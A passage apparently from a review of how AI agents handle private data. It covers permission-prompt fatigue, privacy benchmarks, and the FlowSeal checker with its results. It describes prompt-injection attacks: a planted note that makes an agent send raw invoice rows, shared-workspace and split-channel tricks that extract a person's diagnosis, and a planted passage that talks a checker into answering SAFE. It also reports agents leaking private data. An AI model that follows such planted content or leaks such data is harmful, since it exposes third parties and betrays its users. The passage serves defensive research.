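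*Flowsh* gives a similar example rule for network requests, and Kolluri and colleagues use one for tools that send data out. Deleting the first "allow" would catch the mistaken post, but Alex would then have to answer a question every time a colleague was missing from the readers, even when Alex had asked for exactly that post.

### Asking the user

People who see many permission prompts stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the prompts in its coding agent. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone does not show that users are careless.

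In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and the prompts concerned dangerous commands in general, not data releases. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with its own automated reviewer.

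Prompts that offer "Always Allow" make the problem worse. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people before a user study and found that 13 chose that option just to get rid of prompts, while three read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or deadline pressure. Software that learns a user's privacy preferences from past clicks could therefore learn the wrong ones.

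Even a careful user may lack the facts needed to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing invoices for an outside auditor, who should receive only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

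The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
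| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last prompt states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95 per cent credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the last two prompts did equally badly, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved with each.

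The better prompts also take about twice as long to answer as the short description, so they are practical only if there are few of them. Labels can reduce how many are needed. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across repeated runs of the benchmark. Context labels reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, with similar completion rates. Prudentia, which plans around the policies, needed about a third as many approvals as the agent that asked about every consequential action.

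*Flowsh* reports larger reductions for agents that run shell commands. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of every action it could not guarantee was safe, *Flowsh* needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. Both studies counted the questions an agent would ask, but neither tested whether people answer more carefully when they get fewer of them.

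A designer could further reduce the number of approvals by making each one cover more. Prudentia does this for untrusted data. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for private data, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation. For example, approval to send Priya a sales figure should not make that figure public for the rest of the session. *Flowsh* likewise limits an approved network flow to one destination and one command.

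### Letting the agent's model judge

Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 privacy theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which is a reason to judge releases case by case. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may reasonably share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. A language model can consider the people involved, their relationship and the purpose, which are hard to capture in a fixed list of readers.

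GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39 per cent of the time in ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens, another 2024 benchmark, tested models acting as agents with tools. Shim and colleagues report that models in this test could recognise a privacy norm but did not always follow it. Prompts that stressed privacy reduced the leaks but did not end them.

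Later work had models reason about contextual integrity before acting. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) found that this lowered leakage on PrivacyLens for models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, but made their answers less helpful.

More capable agents do not necessarily disclose less. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested fifteen agents that operate computers. Among those that completed more than 75 per cent of their tasks, leak rates in the runs they attempted differed by up to 84 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent of cases and refused only 1.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 also leaked relatively little, but mainly because it often refused. Both models now have successors, but newer models still exposed restricted facts in tests by Gupta and colleagues.

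These benchmarks mostly measure accidental disclosure, but an outsider who wants the data can also shape the context the model uses to decide whether to release it. Besides the omission attack, in which Emily tried to learn her former husband Mark's diagnosis from Jane's agent, Shim and colleagues tested two others.

In the shared-workspace attack, Emily creates a page of professional notes and leaves a section for Jane's agent to complete. The agent treats this as ordinary collaboration and writes down what it knows about Mark's health. In the split-channel attack, Emily asks the agent in a message to reply only with "completed", while a shared page contains instructions to write out the details of Mark's case. The reply reveals nothing, and a consent procedure that checks the conversation does not cover what the agent writes on the page.

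The three attacks leaked 43.8 to 75.6 per cent of the sensitive items when the agent's prompt set out consent and identity checks as fixed steps. With a prompt from PrivacyLens, which told the agent to consider privacy norms before each action, the shared-workspace attack leaked 89.9 per cent.

### A checker outside the conversation

A separate program can review each action, so that the agent's model does not decide whether a check is needed. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones, leaving the agent to find another way or ask the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps in October.

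In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands and performed no worse in longer sessions. It has a standing rule against sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and it checks whether a repository is public before the agent uploads anything there. After Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier still missed 7 per cent of a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

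*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, objects that users may have little or no control over a language model acting as the reviewer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a language model has no precise specification of what it will allow, so nobody can prove that it will enforce the intended policy.

FlowSeal, the defence by Shim and colleagues, gives its model a narrower job and leaves the rest to ordinary code.

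1. Before the agent starts, the software records each private item's owner and the people who may receive it. It can take these from email senders or document permissions.
2. An interceptor examines every tool call that writes or shares something. It lets through messages to recipients the owner trusts and blocks those to recipients the owner has banned.
3. For any other recipient, it gathers the protected records that this person may not see. A separate language model receives only those records and the outgoing text, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED.
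4. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner to let that recipient have particular records.

In the shared-workspace example, the interceptor stops the agent from writing Mark's diagnosis on the page. The agent then writes a general note about supporting a client, which the checker marks SAFE, meaning that the note reveals nothing from the records. Deliberately releasing the diagnosis requires Mark's consent, even though the agent works for Jane.

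The table compares FlowSeal with the five defences that Shim and colleagues also used in the omission test. The last column comes from a separate test in which the request was legitimate and the owner had instructions to agree if asked.

| Defence | Leaked, shared workspace | Leaked, split channel | Ordinary tasks completed | Authorised items released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt requiring consent | 31.8% | 13.3% | 75.9% | 63.2% |
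| Prompt with fixed steps | 52.2% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 66.6% |
| Stricter version of the steps | 51.8% | 39.7% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Prompt to consider privacy norms | 89.9% | 43.8% | 56.8% | Not tested |
| Second model screening output | 62.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% | 85.6% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.2% | 72.4% | 32.7% |

Across all eight attacks in the simulated tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of items. Among the other defences, the simple consent prompt completed the most ordinary tasks. FlowSeal completed nearly as many and leaked far less. Its extra model calls added about two US cents to a run that cost nine cents without any defence.

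Most of the protection depends on the checker. When the researchers fixed its answer at SAFE, the shared-workspace attack leaked 24.9 per cent. When they fixed it at BLOCKED, leaks stayed at 1.3 per cent, but the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks because every recipient was unknown and the simulated owners ignored requests for consent.

Shim and colleagues also prove that, under FlowSeal, nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof covers the route that data takes to the checker, and assumes that the ownership records are correct and the tools work as intended. It gives no limit on how often the checker errs. The only evidence on the checker's error rate is the measured leak rates, and the researchers report that paraphrased facts sometimes get past the checker.

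They exclude prompt injection from their threat model, arguing that recent models resist it better and that other filters are available. But the checker must read the outgoing text, which an attacker may have influenced. A planted passage could try to persuade the checker to answer SAFE, so the decision is not robust as Myers and colleagues define it. Giving the checker only two inputs leaves less room for such persuasion than giving it a whole conversation, but the tests did not measure how much less.

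When disclosure was the right outcome, FlowSeal did worst of the defences tested, releasing 32.7 per cent of the authorised items compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent for the others. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run against 0.92 to 1.01. The 72.4 per cent completion rate does not reflect this loss, because the ordinary tasks, unlike booking a flight, required no private data.
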